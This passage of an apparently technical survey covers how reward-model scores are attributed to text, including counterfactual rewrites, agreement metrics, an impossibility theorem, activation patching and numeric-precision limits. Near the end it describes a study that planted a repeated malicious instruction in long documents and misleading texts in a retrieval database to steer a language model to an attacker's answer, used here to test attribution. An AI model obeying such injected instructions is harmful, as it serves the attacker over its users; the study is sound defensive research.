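In both cases, δ is the score with the attribute minus the score without it, and the original response's score is not used. Averaging δ over all the responses gives the average treatment effect. One can also average separately over responses that originally had the attribute and those that lacked it. These two averages may differ, much as the results of Jiang and colleagues' edits to winners and losers did.

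In one test, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to reviews that did. Two of their examples show how the estimates differ.

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

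For these two reviews, the naive estimate of the vowel's effect is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. The single-rewrite estimates are −2.0 and 0, which average −1.0. The RATE estimates are 0 and −0.1, which average −0.05. In the full experiment, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of misspelled words rose, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

Another test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and measured how length affected its score. This effect should also be close to zero. The researchers resampled film reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate changed sharply and the single-rewrite estimate fell slightly below zero, but the RATE estimate hardly changed.

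### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two main assumptions. One is that the rewriter's unwanted changes have the same distribution whether it adds the attribute or removes it. The other is that the reward is a sum of two parts,

r = g(attribute, features the rewriter never changes) + u(features the rewriter may change)

If E[u] is the average value of u after a rewrite, the expected difference is

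E[δ] = (g₁ + E[u]) − (g₀ + E[u]) = g₁ − g₀

where g₁ and g₀ are the values of g with and without the attribute. The rewriter doesn't have to make the same change every time. It only has to make each kind of change equally often in both directions. Reber and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient for RATE to work and don't claim that real rewriters and reward models satisfy them.

The toy reward r = 2a + 1.5(b + c − bc) violates the second assumption. Suppose a correct response has a polite opening but no polite closing, and the rewriter always adds one. The true effect of the opening is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5. After rewriting, the versions with and without the opening both have a polite closing and score 3.5, so RATE estimates the effect as 0. Although the closing is added to both versions, the error doesn't cancel, because the closing makes the opening redundant.

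### How much the correction matters

On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues published eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a dataset of plain-language explanations, with ArmoRM's scores for all three versions. Averages over these eight roughly show the difference for length.

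| Method | Texts compared | Estimated effect of being longer |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Long originals and short originals | 0.014 |
| Single rewrite | Originals and rewrites | 0.019 |
| RATE | Rewrites and rewrites of rewrites | 0.002 |

Nadaf found average ArmoRM margins of 0.02 to 0.10 between benchmark responses, so an effect of 0.019 could matter in a close comparison, while an effect of 0.002 would hardly matter. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, since their individual RATE values range from −0.009 to 0.010, but the estimate is in the same direction as the full results.

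One of the eight texts begins in lower case and repeats the word "first". Its score rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o made it longer, and fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it again. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from better writing rather than length.

The evidence doesn't fully support Reber and colleagues' suggestion that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. RATE treats length as either "longer" or "shorter" and doesn't record by how much. If the second rewrite is still longer than the original, RATE compares two texts of more similar length, which would also shrink the estimate. Reporting the word counts of all three versions would show how much of the difference this explains.

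Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same correction in their tests of surface features. A language model first exaggerated a feature such as structure or jargon, then rewrote the result to produce a new base response. The preference models compared the two rewrites. People also judged 100 of these pairs for each feature, a step RATE does not require.

*BiasReducer* (2026) corrects differently for unintended changes made by the rewriter. For verbosity and for emoji and exclamation marks, it compares a rewrite that changes the attribute with a matched control rewrite. Its model also has a separate coordinate for changes common to different kinds of rewrite, to avoid counting them as part of a named attribute.

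### Using edits to train reward models

Edits that reveal a shortcut may also help to remove it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method called Crome. A language model identifies attributes that should affect quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of those attributes. The better and worse versions of an answer then form an ordinary training pair.

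To reduce sensitivity to everything else, Crome takes two answers and pairs them with an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant any more, so the training label is a tie. With Δ as the margin between them, the loss for a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Crome therefore trains the reward model to ignore differences in length or style without anyone having to list or edit those features. Srivastava and colleagues also tried paraphrasing answers to vary their style, but they warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content.

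For a Bradley–Terry reward model built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 79.1% to 85.5%. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 69.3% to 84.1%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs, reached 83.5% overall and did better than Crome on the difficult chat questions. Of the variants tested, the one with unrelated-question ties did best on RewardBench. But on a benchmark of reworded inputs, the best variant used rewritten answers for its ties, so avoiding edits did not always help.

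*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits only to measure sensitivity during training. Its rules strip Markdown, shorten repetitive answers and replace confident or formulaic phrases in the preferred response. Because the rules are fixed, no language model polishes the text. Checks reject an edit if too few of the original tokens remain, and edits to mathematics and code must preserve every number.

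For each edited version, the method calculates how far the margin over the rejected response moves and whether the ranking flips. It averages the margin changes, adds a penalty for flips and calls the result the sensitivity s. The training pair then receives the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Without any flips, an average margin change of 0.3 points reduces the pair's weight to 0.7, and a change of 0.9 or more reduces it to the minimum of 0.1. The margin change is an absolute value, so an edit that helps the preferred response lowers the weight as much as one that hurts it.

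On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can separate substance from style, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 69.0% to 73.1%. Its accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 72.2% to 74.2%.

When Liu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 66.4%, below that of standard training. An edit's effect is specific to one reward model at one stage of training and may differ after the weights change. Auditors should therefore repeat their edits on the final reward model instead of relying on results from an earlier version.

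### Trying every substitution

A long response has too many possible rewrites to test them all, but it is possible to test every one-token response. For their "greatest thing" question, Christian and colleagues scored every token in the vocabulary, which took about 128,000 scorings for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma 2. They kept the prompt fixed and didn't use a rewriter, which could have introduced other changes.

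The measured effect of a word depends on which alternative it is compared with. One 3-billion-parameter model gave "love" 2.3 points and "freedom" 3.4, while its average score over the vocabulary shared by the ten models was −6.8. "Love" therefore scores 9.1 points above the average token but 1.1 below "freedom". Scoring every substitute shows how the reward model would respond to each one, but doesn't determine which to use as the reference.

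The full rankings also showed differences that a few chosen edits could have missed. In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a small number scored far above the rest. The models' rankings were positively correlated but far from identical. Models built on the same base model tended to have more similar rankings, even after the researchers accounted for the models' positions on RewardBench. This suggests that reward models inherit some preferences from the language models they start from.

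The models' sensitivity to sentiment depended on the wording of the question. When the question asked for the best thing ever, scores generally rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the models were on average more sensitive to differences among negative words. The second ranking was not the reverse of the first, because many tokens scored badly on both questions and evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both. A word's effect under one prompt may therefore differ under another.

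Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. They had the models score more than 7,000 of its items, many of them several words long. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two reward models. "Black people" ranked around 200th among the site's users but 6,591st on average among the models. In the one-token test, one model placed "homosexuals" near the bottom of its list, among fragments of broken code. The researchers suspect that such terms appear disproportionately in rejected training examples. The website's users are not a representative sample, but that doesn't explain why a model would score a neutral term for a group of people about as low as broken code.

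Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as responses get longer, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token responses. For longer answers, the researchers used gradients to search for high- and low-scoring strings, many of which were ungrammatical. The one-token results can't show how a word's effect changes inside a paragraph, where other words may make it redundant or reverse its meaning.

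### Limits of edits as a standard

An edit effect is the exact score difference between two texts, but it is less informative about the edited attribute when the texts also differ in other ways. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make replies more positive. One reply apologised for not understanding the question and asked what "task rabbit" meant. GPT-4o replaced it with an explanation of the Task Rabbit service, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. An estimate based on this single rewrite would attribute the whole increase to positive sentiment. The second rewrite scored 0.094, so RATE would attribute only 0.014 to sentiment. But both rewrites answer the question, so the estimate no longer describes the effect of sentiment on a request for clarification.

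A second rewrite can't separate features that change together. Another reply listed what a criminal justice degree can do. GPT-4o made the sentiment negative by listing what the degree can't do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Restoring the positive sentiment also restored the original meaning, and the score returned to 0.109. RATE therefore attributes 0.070 points to sentiment, although the facts changed along with the tone. This breaks the assumption that unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions. Averaging over more replies won't correct the error if the rewriter often changes the facts in this way.

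Apologies have the same problem. "I'm sorry for the trouble" expresses sympathy, acknowledges the customer's difficulty and makes the reply more polite. A rewriter can remove the word "sorry" and keep the acknowledgement, or remove both. Srivastava and colleagues call generating ideal textual counterfactuals intractable, and Reber and colleagues accept that judging a rewrite's quality is subjective because no correct version exists for comparison. More specific instructions make the edit more consistent but also change which feature it measures.

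The three fluent edits of the lamp reply gave effects of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Each is correct for its own comparison, but they can't all serve as the apology's true value in a test of an attribution method. Leave-one-out with deletion would match the 0.6 exactly, because it makes the same edit, but would look badly wrong against the 0.1 from the full rewrite. To keep the test fair, the tester has to choose the edit before looking at the attributions, and can't choose it because it favours a particular method.

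## Whether attributions agree with interventions

Once a tester has chosen the edits, each span of a response has two numbers, its attribution and the drop in score from editing it. Several measures compare these two sets of numbers, and they can give different results for the same response.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose a shop's chatbot writes a reply with five spans. The values are invented.

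| Span | Attribution | Edit effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Answer | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Reason | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Note on the warranty | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Closing question | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The Spearman rank correlation compares the two orderings. If d_i is the difference between span i's two ranks and n is the number of spans, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

The correlation ρ is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Here the squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 0.5. Some studies ignore the signs and rank by absolute size. Doing so here would lower ρ to 0.2, because the closing question would rank above the warranty note.

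Sign agreement is the share of spans for which the attribution and the edit effect have the same sign, here four out of five. High values can arise by chance. If 80% of attributions and 80% of edit effects are positive, the signs agree 68% of the time even when the two are unrelated.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked spans that both lists share. The top two by attribution are the apology and the answer, and the top two by edit effect are the answer and the warranty note, so the overlap is 50%. Picking two spans at random would give an average overlap of 40%.

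Two more measures change a group of spans together. If T contains the top-ranked spans,

comprehensiveness = r(x, y) − r(x, y without T)

sufficiency = r(x, y) − r(x, only T)

A good map should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, since the score should fall a lot when T is removed and very little when only T is kept. Some papers reverse sufficiency so that higher is better. As with attributions, comparisons between reward models should express these drops as shares of a typical margin. Unlike a probability, a reward score has no lower limit, so a few badly broken texts can dominate an average.

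A single five-span response is little evidence about a method, so a test needs many responses. The best approach is to calculate the correlation within each response and then look at the distribution. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) does this with two general language models. It uses integrated gradients to divide the effect of a set of changes to the models' hidden states among them, then cancels one change at a time and measures the result. Pooling all the responses into one correlation is riskier because, if some responses have large attributions and large effects throughout, the pooled correlation can be high even when the map orders the spans within each response at random.

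### Tests that repeat the method

An attribution method does well in a test that repeats its own calculation. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* defines a token's attribution as the change in score when padding replaces that token. If a test makes the same replacements, the attributions and the measured score changes have a correlation of 1 on every response, whatever the reward model does. The paper's faster gradient estimate would have a lower correlation, but the gap would measure only its approximation error.

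*DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for language models, has a similar advantage. It replaces selected prompt tokens with an end-of-sequence marker, measures how the probability of a fixed response changes, and divides that change among the replaced tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, fits its coefficients to removal experiments and was also tested by removing text.

Comparing attribution methods by how well they predict removals is reasonable if the user wants to predict removals, but it does not show that the best-scoring method is more faithful in general. In the toy reward, leave-one-out predicts the effect of each individual removal but not the effect of removing both courtesies together.

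The tester's choice of filler can favour even an attribution method that removes no tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested attributions by setting token embeddings to zero, which matches the zero reference input that many users choose for integrated gradients. One test removed the highest-ranked tokens, and another removed all the others. Both then measured the probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to the correct next token. The table summarises the results over different numbers of tokens for two tasks, answering questions about a passage and judging the sentiment of film reviews. LTP is the paper's own method.

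| Method | Passage: top tokens removed (lower is better) | Passage: only top tokens kept (higher is better) | Reviews: top tokens removed | Reviews: only top tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.6 | 52.4 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| Plain gradient | 50.0 | 46.7 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Gradient times input | 34.1 | 63.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 17.9 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 92.4 |
| Last-layer attention | 22.0 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 91.6 |
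| Mean attention | 17.1 | 89.5 | 79.9 | 91.4 |
| LTP | 17.7 | 92.5 | 69.3 | 99.5 |

On the passage questions, integrated gradients and attention did far better than random, while the plain gradient did no better than random. On the reviews, every method except LTP was within about seven points of random. This is probably because the answer to a factual question depends on a few words in the passage, whereas reviewers usually express their verdict several times. A preference score for a chatbot response is probably closer to the review case. The good results for attention also call for caution, because the test uses only how each method ranks the tokens and so can't detect that attention weights have no sign.

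The amount of text removed can also distort a comparison. One kind of test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sets the embeddings of the other words to zero. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test rewards methods with high average attributions. On film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 for sufficiency (higher is better here), while integrated gradients kept 18 and scored 0.089. The random attributions beat every established method in the comparison.

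The remedy is to raise every attribution to a power α, chosen separately for each map so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. After this correction, all the methods beat random attributions on average sufficiency for both language models, one from the Llama family and one from the Mistral family. On average comprehensiveness, some methods did not beat random attributions. Last-layer attention scored 0.768 with one of the models, against 0.779 for random attributions, and integrated gradients and random attributions both scored 0.499 with the other. Most methods had an advantage only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan leave open whether the tasks need that much context or the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

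The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness with both models, but its clearest lead comes from one dataset, which consists of yes-or-no questions. Values on that dataset ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4, while those on the other four stayed below 0.9. Without the yes-or-no questions, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, last-layer attention 0.57 and random attributions 0.50.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

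Experiments like these can't show that a method will work on the next model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that there is no such guarantee for methods that are complete and linear, a large family that includes integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity has a narrower meaning here than in the axioms for integrated gradients. It means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution must depend only on its own function.

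The theorem has two further premises. First, the feature must be able to take a range of values around its current one, and the reference must have values outside that range. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that combine any behaviour near the input with different behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second premise because they can reproduce piecewise linear functions.

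A small example shows why the premises cause trouble. Suppose a response contains four polite phrases, the reference contains none, and two reward models give these points for politeness:

| Number of polite phrases | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If politeness is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the points for four polite phrases minus the points for none, which is 1 in both models. If the models also add separate terms for other features, linearity keeps the attribution for politeness at 1. An auditor who sees only this attribution can't tell which model produced it, even though a fifth polite phrase raises the score by 0.25 in model A and lowers it by 0.5 in model B.

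Bilodeau and colleagues set up a hypothesis test in which an auditor uses the attributions to decide whether the score rises or falls as a feature increases. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct verdict among the models where the score rises, and sensitivity is the lowest among those where it falls. An auditor who ignores the attributions and answers "falls" with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which add up to 1. No rule based on complete and linear attributions can guarantee a higher total.

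A positive attribution in a heat map therefore doesn't imply that more of the feature would raise the score, and a zero doesn't imply that the score is insensitive to the feature. Both inferences are common. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. For very small changes, the plain gradient is more reliable, since it would be positive for model A and negative for model B. The paper also reports that attributions fail on average, both in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images.

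The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every model in a rich class. It doesn't show that trained reward models behave like model B. Extra knowledge about the model can also make the inference valid. For example, if the auditor knew that politeness never lowers the score, an attribution of 1 would rule out model B.

The theorem also doesn't rule out predicting how the score changes when a feature returns to its reference value. Complete and linear methods predict this correctly if features don't interact. For example, removing all four polite phrases lowers the score by exactly 1 in both models, as the attribution indicates. Many questions about tokens take this form because a word is either present or absent, whereas the theorem's argument needs features with more than a few possible values. Interactions remain a problem, since two versions of the toy reward had identical Shapley values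 but lost different amounts from the same deletion.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model many times to answer it. For a reward model, this means scoring edited responses, each of which takes one forward pass. Attributions are most useful for deciding which edits to try when there are too many to try them all.

### Layer components in two reward models

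Nadaf compared attributions with interventions inside two reward models. Nadaf's attribution method splits the score exactly among layer components. The intervention, activation patching, runs the model on the preferred response, replaces one component's output with that component's output for the rejected response, and records the change in score.

Each model has 64 components, with one attention block and one feed-forward block in each of its 32 layers. Nadaf calculated the rank correlation between the absolute attributions and the absolute patching effects for one preference pair in each of three categories.

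| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (p = 0.0002) | −0.282 (p = 0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (p = 0.042) | 0.125 (p = 0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (p = 0.598) | 0.075 (p = 0.556) |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The p-values are probably too small, because they are calculated as if the 64 components were independent, although all of them belong to one network processing one pair of texts. The correlation also depends on the measure used. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was 0.42, not 0.125, because a few extreme components dominated it. The sample is small because patching is slow. On one high-end GPU, attributing the score takes about 10 seconds per pair, while patching all 64 components takes about half an hour.

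In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward blocks had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. The largest patching effects came from the first two feed-forward blocks, at 30.31 and 11.53 points, and the first attention block, at 6.09. Nadaf explains the mismatch by redundancy, arguing that other paths through the network can compensate for a late component but cannot replace what the early layers supply. Jantsch and colleagues describe a related limitation in language models, where direct contributions omit a component's effects through later layers. Patching includes those indirect effects.

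Another difference is that the attribution uses a component's output only at the last token, while the patch replaces the output at every position the two sequences share. Patching the first feed-forward block might therefore amount to swapping the whole text, because that block's output at each position still depends heavily on the word there.

The score fell by 30.31, which suggests that the patch did more than swap one response's information for the other's. A complete swap would lower the score by the margin between the two responses. Skywork's average margin for helpfulness was 6.4, and the fall was nearly five times that. The margin for this pair may have been unusually large, but the patched state also mixes the two responses. The feed-forward block supplies information about the rejected response's words, while the embeddings and the first attention block still supply the preferred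 response's words. The reward model was not trained on such mixtures. Nadaf warns that patching can produce unfamiliar internal states, and the library includes a tool to detect them.

The late components may show near-zero effects simply because the patch misaligns the two responses. It runs from the start of the sequence to the end of the shorter text. If the rejected response is shorter, the last token of the preferred response, where the score is read, keeps its original state. Patching the final feed-forward block would then have no effect, however much that block contributes to the score, because no later layer moves information between positions. Redundancy can't explain this zero, since no later layer could compensate. If the rejected response is longer, the last token receives a state from the middle of that response. Patching only the last token, with the state from the end of the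 rejected response, would fix the misalignment.

The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence about heat maps, because they concern components rather than tokens, come from three pairs per model, and may partly result from how the patch aligns the texts. They do show that attributions can add up exactly to the score and still rank a model's components very differently than an intervention does.

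Attributions can still narrow the search for internal parts that affect the score. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features, might give one layer of a preference model 32,000 features. Ablating them one at a time (removing each from the hidden state and rescoring the text) would take up to 32,000 forward passes per text. A gradient estimate can rank all of them at once, so researchers can ablate only the top 300 and report the effects they measure rather than the estimates. This can miss features that the estimate wrongly ranked low, so it is worth ablating a random sample of the remaining features too.

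### Tests with known answers

Another approach is to build a model with a known shortcut. The tester adds a particular word to training texts with one label, trains a classifier and confirms that it relies on the word. A faithful attribution method should then rank that word near the top. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposed such a protocol for text classifiers and applied it to many configurations of four popular methods. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed as inferior revealed the shortcut better than supposedly superior ones. An auditor therefore can't rely on reputation alone to choose between configurations such as gradient norm and gradient times input.

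The same test would be easy to run on a reward model, such as the one in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that learned from falsely labelled pairs to favour bold text. A faithful map of its scores should highlight the asterisks around bold words. A method that passes this test might still miss a shortcut such as a confident tone, which has no single token to highlight.

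*UNMASK* looks for shortcuts that nobody planted. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes a short program to detect each one. Statistical tests select the patterns associated with a label. GPT-4o then edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. *UNMASK* concludes that the classifier uses the pattern only if the edits significantly lower the probability it gives to the associated label. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

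The main experiment used classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Of ten patterns with a strong statistical association, BERT, an older language model, used nine, and its successor RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio in the data was 10.01. An association in the training data is therefore a reason to test whether the model uses a feature, but it doesn't prove that the model does.

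For sentiment classifiers, *UNMASK* tested 13 word patterns across two datasets and found no significant effect for any of them, despite average odds ratios of about 5. The paper considers this the correct result because sentiment words are central to the task, not a shortcut. Another possible explanation is that the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so an edit that removes "brilliant" must leave or add other praise. The result shows that the classifier doesn't need that particular word, but it may still raise the score in the original sentence. A heat map that highlights "brilliant" could therefore match leave-one-out perfectly and still fail this test.

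Some edits removed several patterns together, so their combined effect is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes. On a dataset of toxic comments, all ten patterns passed when the editor could remove co-occurring patterns together, but one failed for BERT when the editor had to remove it alone.

*UNMASK* ran only its discovery and statistical stages on the preferred and rejected answers in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. No reward model scored any edits. The strong association between apologetic refusals and preferred answers is therefore still untested as a claim about reward models, as are those for length and Markdown headers. The missing stage would only need to measure the fall in reward score instead of the fall in a label's probability.

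### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

No published study appears to have compared token attributions with fluent counterfactual edits on a scalar reward model. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* used GPT-4o, rather than attributions from the reward model, to choose the words to edit.

*RewardExplainer* comes closest to checking attributions against interventions, although it tests verbal explanations. Each explanation names a behaviour that the reward model supposedly favours. A language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The table shows the pass rates for three reward models. Ranges cover the results from three explainer models.

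| Source of the explanations | FsfairX | Skywork 1.7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| *RewardExplainer* before feedback from edits | 32–33% | 25–28% | 36–40% |
| *RewardExplainer* after feedback from edits | 44–48% | 38–41% | 43–45% |

GPT-4o's explanations failed in more than 60% of cases, so even a capable language model is often wrong about what drives the score. Heat maps could mislead in the same way, since people often judge them by whether the highlighted words look important. Training the explainer on feedback from edits helped, but more than half of its explanations still failed at least one of the two tests. The improvement is also partly circular, because the explainer learned from the same kind of edits that the test used.

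Some failures may occur because the rewriter did not add the behaviour properly or changed something else. Reber and colleagues address the bias from these unintended changes by rewriting twice. Some successes may be luck, since even an irrelevant edit moves the score up or down. A fair test therefore needs a control edit unrelated to the explanation.

### A test for any reward model

The following procedure compares a map's top span with a random span of the same length. It requires the reward model, an attribution method, a language model to do the rewriting and a few hundred responses.

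1. Divide each response into spans by a fixed rule, such as one span per sentence, and write the edit instruction before computing any attributions.
2. Add up the token attributions in each span and select the span with the highest total.
3. Select another span at random from the same response, with about the same number of tokens. Leave out responses that have no suitable match.
4. Make two copies of the response. In each copy, have the language model replace one of the two spans with a neutral passage of similar length. Give it the same instruction both times, and don't reveal which span the map selected. Use a program to copy the rest of the text so that it stays identical.
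5. Score both copies with the reward model.

If y_T is the copy with the top span edited and y_R is the copy with the random span edited, the difference between the two effects is

D = [r(x, y) − r(x, y_T)] − [r(x, y) − r(x, y_R)] = r(x, y_R) − r(x, y_T)

The original response's score cancels, and so does any general effect of rewriting, such as more polished wording, on average, if it is equally strong in both copies. Matching the spans by length matters because summing token attributions favours long spans, and replacing a long span usually changes more of the response.

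A positive average D means that editing the spans selected by the map lowers the score more than editing random ones. If 200 responses give an average D of 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 1.5/√200 ≈ 0.11, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.51. An effect of 0.1 points would be too small to detect with this sample. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 900 responses. The tester should also report the share of responses with a positive D, since a few large values can make the average positive.

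Random spans are a weak baseline, so the tester should repeat the procedure with simple rules in place of the map, such as always selecting the first sentence or asking a language model which sentence matters most. If the map does no better than these rules, the auditor has little reason to compute gradients. Leave-one-out with deletion is a stronger baseline, and it has no built-in advantage here because the test replaces text with fluent sentences rather than deleting it.

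If the average is near zero, the map may have highlighted the wrong spans, or it may have highlighted spans whose content is repeated elsewhere in the response, so that editing one of them changes the score little. To tell which, the tester can edit the top span together with every other span that serves the same purpose, such as all the apologies, and compare the result with edits to an equal number of random spans. If the score falls much further than it does with the random edits, redundancy was hiding the effect.

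## Long responses and features spread over the whole text

Most of the examples so far had five spans or fewer, so changing one span could change the score a lot. Chatbots also write essays and worked solutions of several thousand tokens, in which few single words matter much. Attribution gets harder with length for several separate reasons, and solving one of these problems may not help with the others.

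### Effects smaller than the rounding

If a 1,000-token response scores 3 points above its reference input, complete attributions average 0.003 points per token. Many reward models run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format too coarse to register such a small change in a typical score. According to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), BF16 stores 7 bits of a number's mantissa, the part that holds its digits, so there are 2⁷ = 128 steps between 4 and 8, each 4/128 ≈ 0.031 points.

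| Format | Stored mantissa bits | Step for scores from 4 to 8 | Step for scores from 16 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.0000005 | 0.000002 |

The rounding errors don't average out over the tokens of a response, because every removal starts from the same score. Suppose the exact score is 5.010, which BF16 stores as 5.000. Removing a token worth 0.003 gives 5.007, which is also stored as 5.000, so a leave-one-out map of such tokens is blank. If the exact score is instead 5.017, BF16 stores it as 5.031. Removing one of these tokens gives 5.014, which is stored as 5.000, so each token appears to be worth 0.031, ten times its real effect. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, but adding a constant to every score can increase the errors by pushing the scores into a range where the values BF16 can store are further apart.

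Computing only the last operation in FP32 removes this final rounding. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) does this for the relevance scores of search systems, where it breaks up large groups of tied documents. For a reward head, this means converting h, w and b to FP32 before calculating w · h + b. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), rounding the final outputs of two language models to BF16 left 132 and 177 records tied at a decision threshold, close to the 147 and 189 ties measured under BF16. Rounding to FP16 left only 10 and 26. The final rounding determined how many records tied but not which ones.

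The layers below the head also round their results, and a more precise head can't undo that. In *Relax* (2026), training software and text-generation software ran the same 4-billion-parameter language model, and their log-probabilities differed by 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16. The BF16 difference is about four times the 0.003 points at stake for each token, although it is a difference in log-probabilities, not reward scores. An auditor can measure the same kind of noise in a reward model by scoring one response in batches of different sizes, and should disregard any token effect smaller than the spread of those scores.

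Computing a gradient doesn't require subtracting two nearly equal scores. Floating-point formats keep about as many digits for 0.003 as for 5, so a small gradient doesn't vanish, though it still contains errors from the layers. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* warns that its gradient estimates can be noisy, so it gives every token the full reward of its step plus a bonus proportional to its share of the attributions. The bonuses within a step add up to half the step's reward, so the average bonus in a 1,000-token step is 0.05% of that reward. The token rewards are therefore almost equal unless a few tokens receive most of the attribution.

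### Points made more than once

Long responses often repeat themselves. An essay may state its conclusion in the introduction, body and ending. Suppose a reward model adds up to 1 point for a safety warning, and each mention adds half of what remains, so k mentions add 1 − 0.5^k points.

| Mentions | Points earned together | Leave-one-out value of each | Sum of those values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
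| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

When a response mentions the warning five times, leave-one-out finds less than a fifth of the warning's effect. Each value is only one BF16 step, the smallest difference that BF16 can represent between scores from 4 to 8.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, showed how badly leave-one-out can fail when text is repeated. They explained text generated by a language model, not a reward score. They inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents averaging between 10,600 and 18,400 words, then tried to identify which 100-word passages had made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give the attacker's answer. In a second test, they planted five misleading texts per question in a database, and the model read 50 texts retrieved from it. Precision is the share of a method's reported passages that were malicious.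 The ranges cover three datasets for each test.

| Method | Precision, long documents | Precision, retrieved texts | Seconds per long document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.05–0.08 | 0.11–0.33 | 7–11 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 | 182–464 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68–0.79 | 0.71–0.82 | 418–1,043 |
| Local linear model | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 | 362–648 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94–0.98 | 0.75–0.87 | 4–5 |
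| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 | 359–645 |

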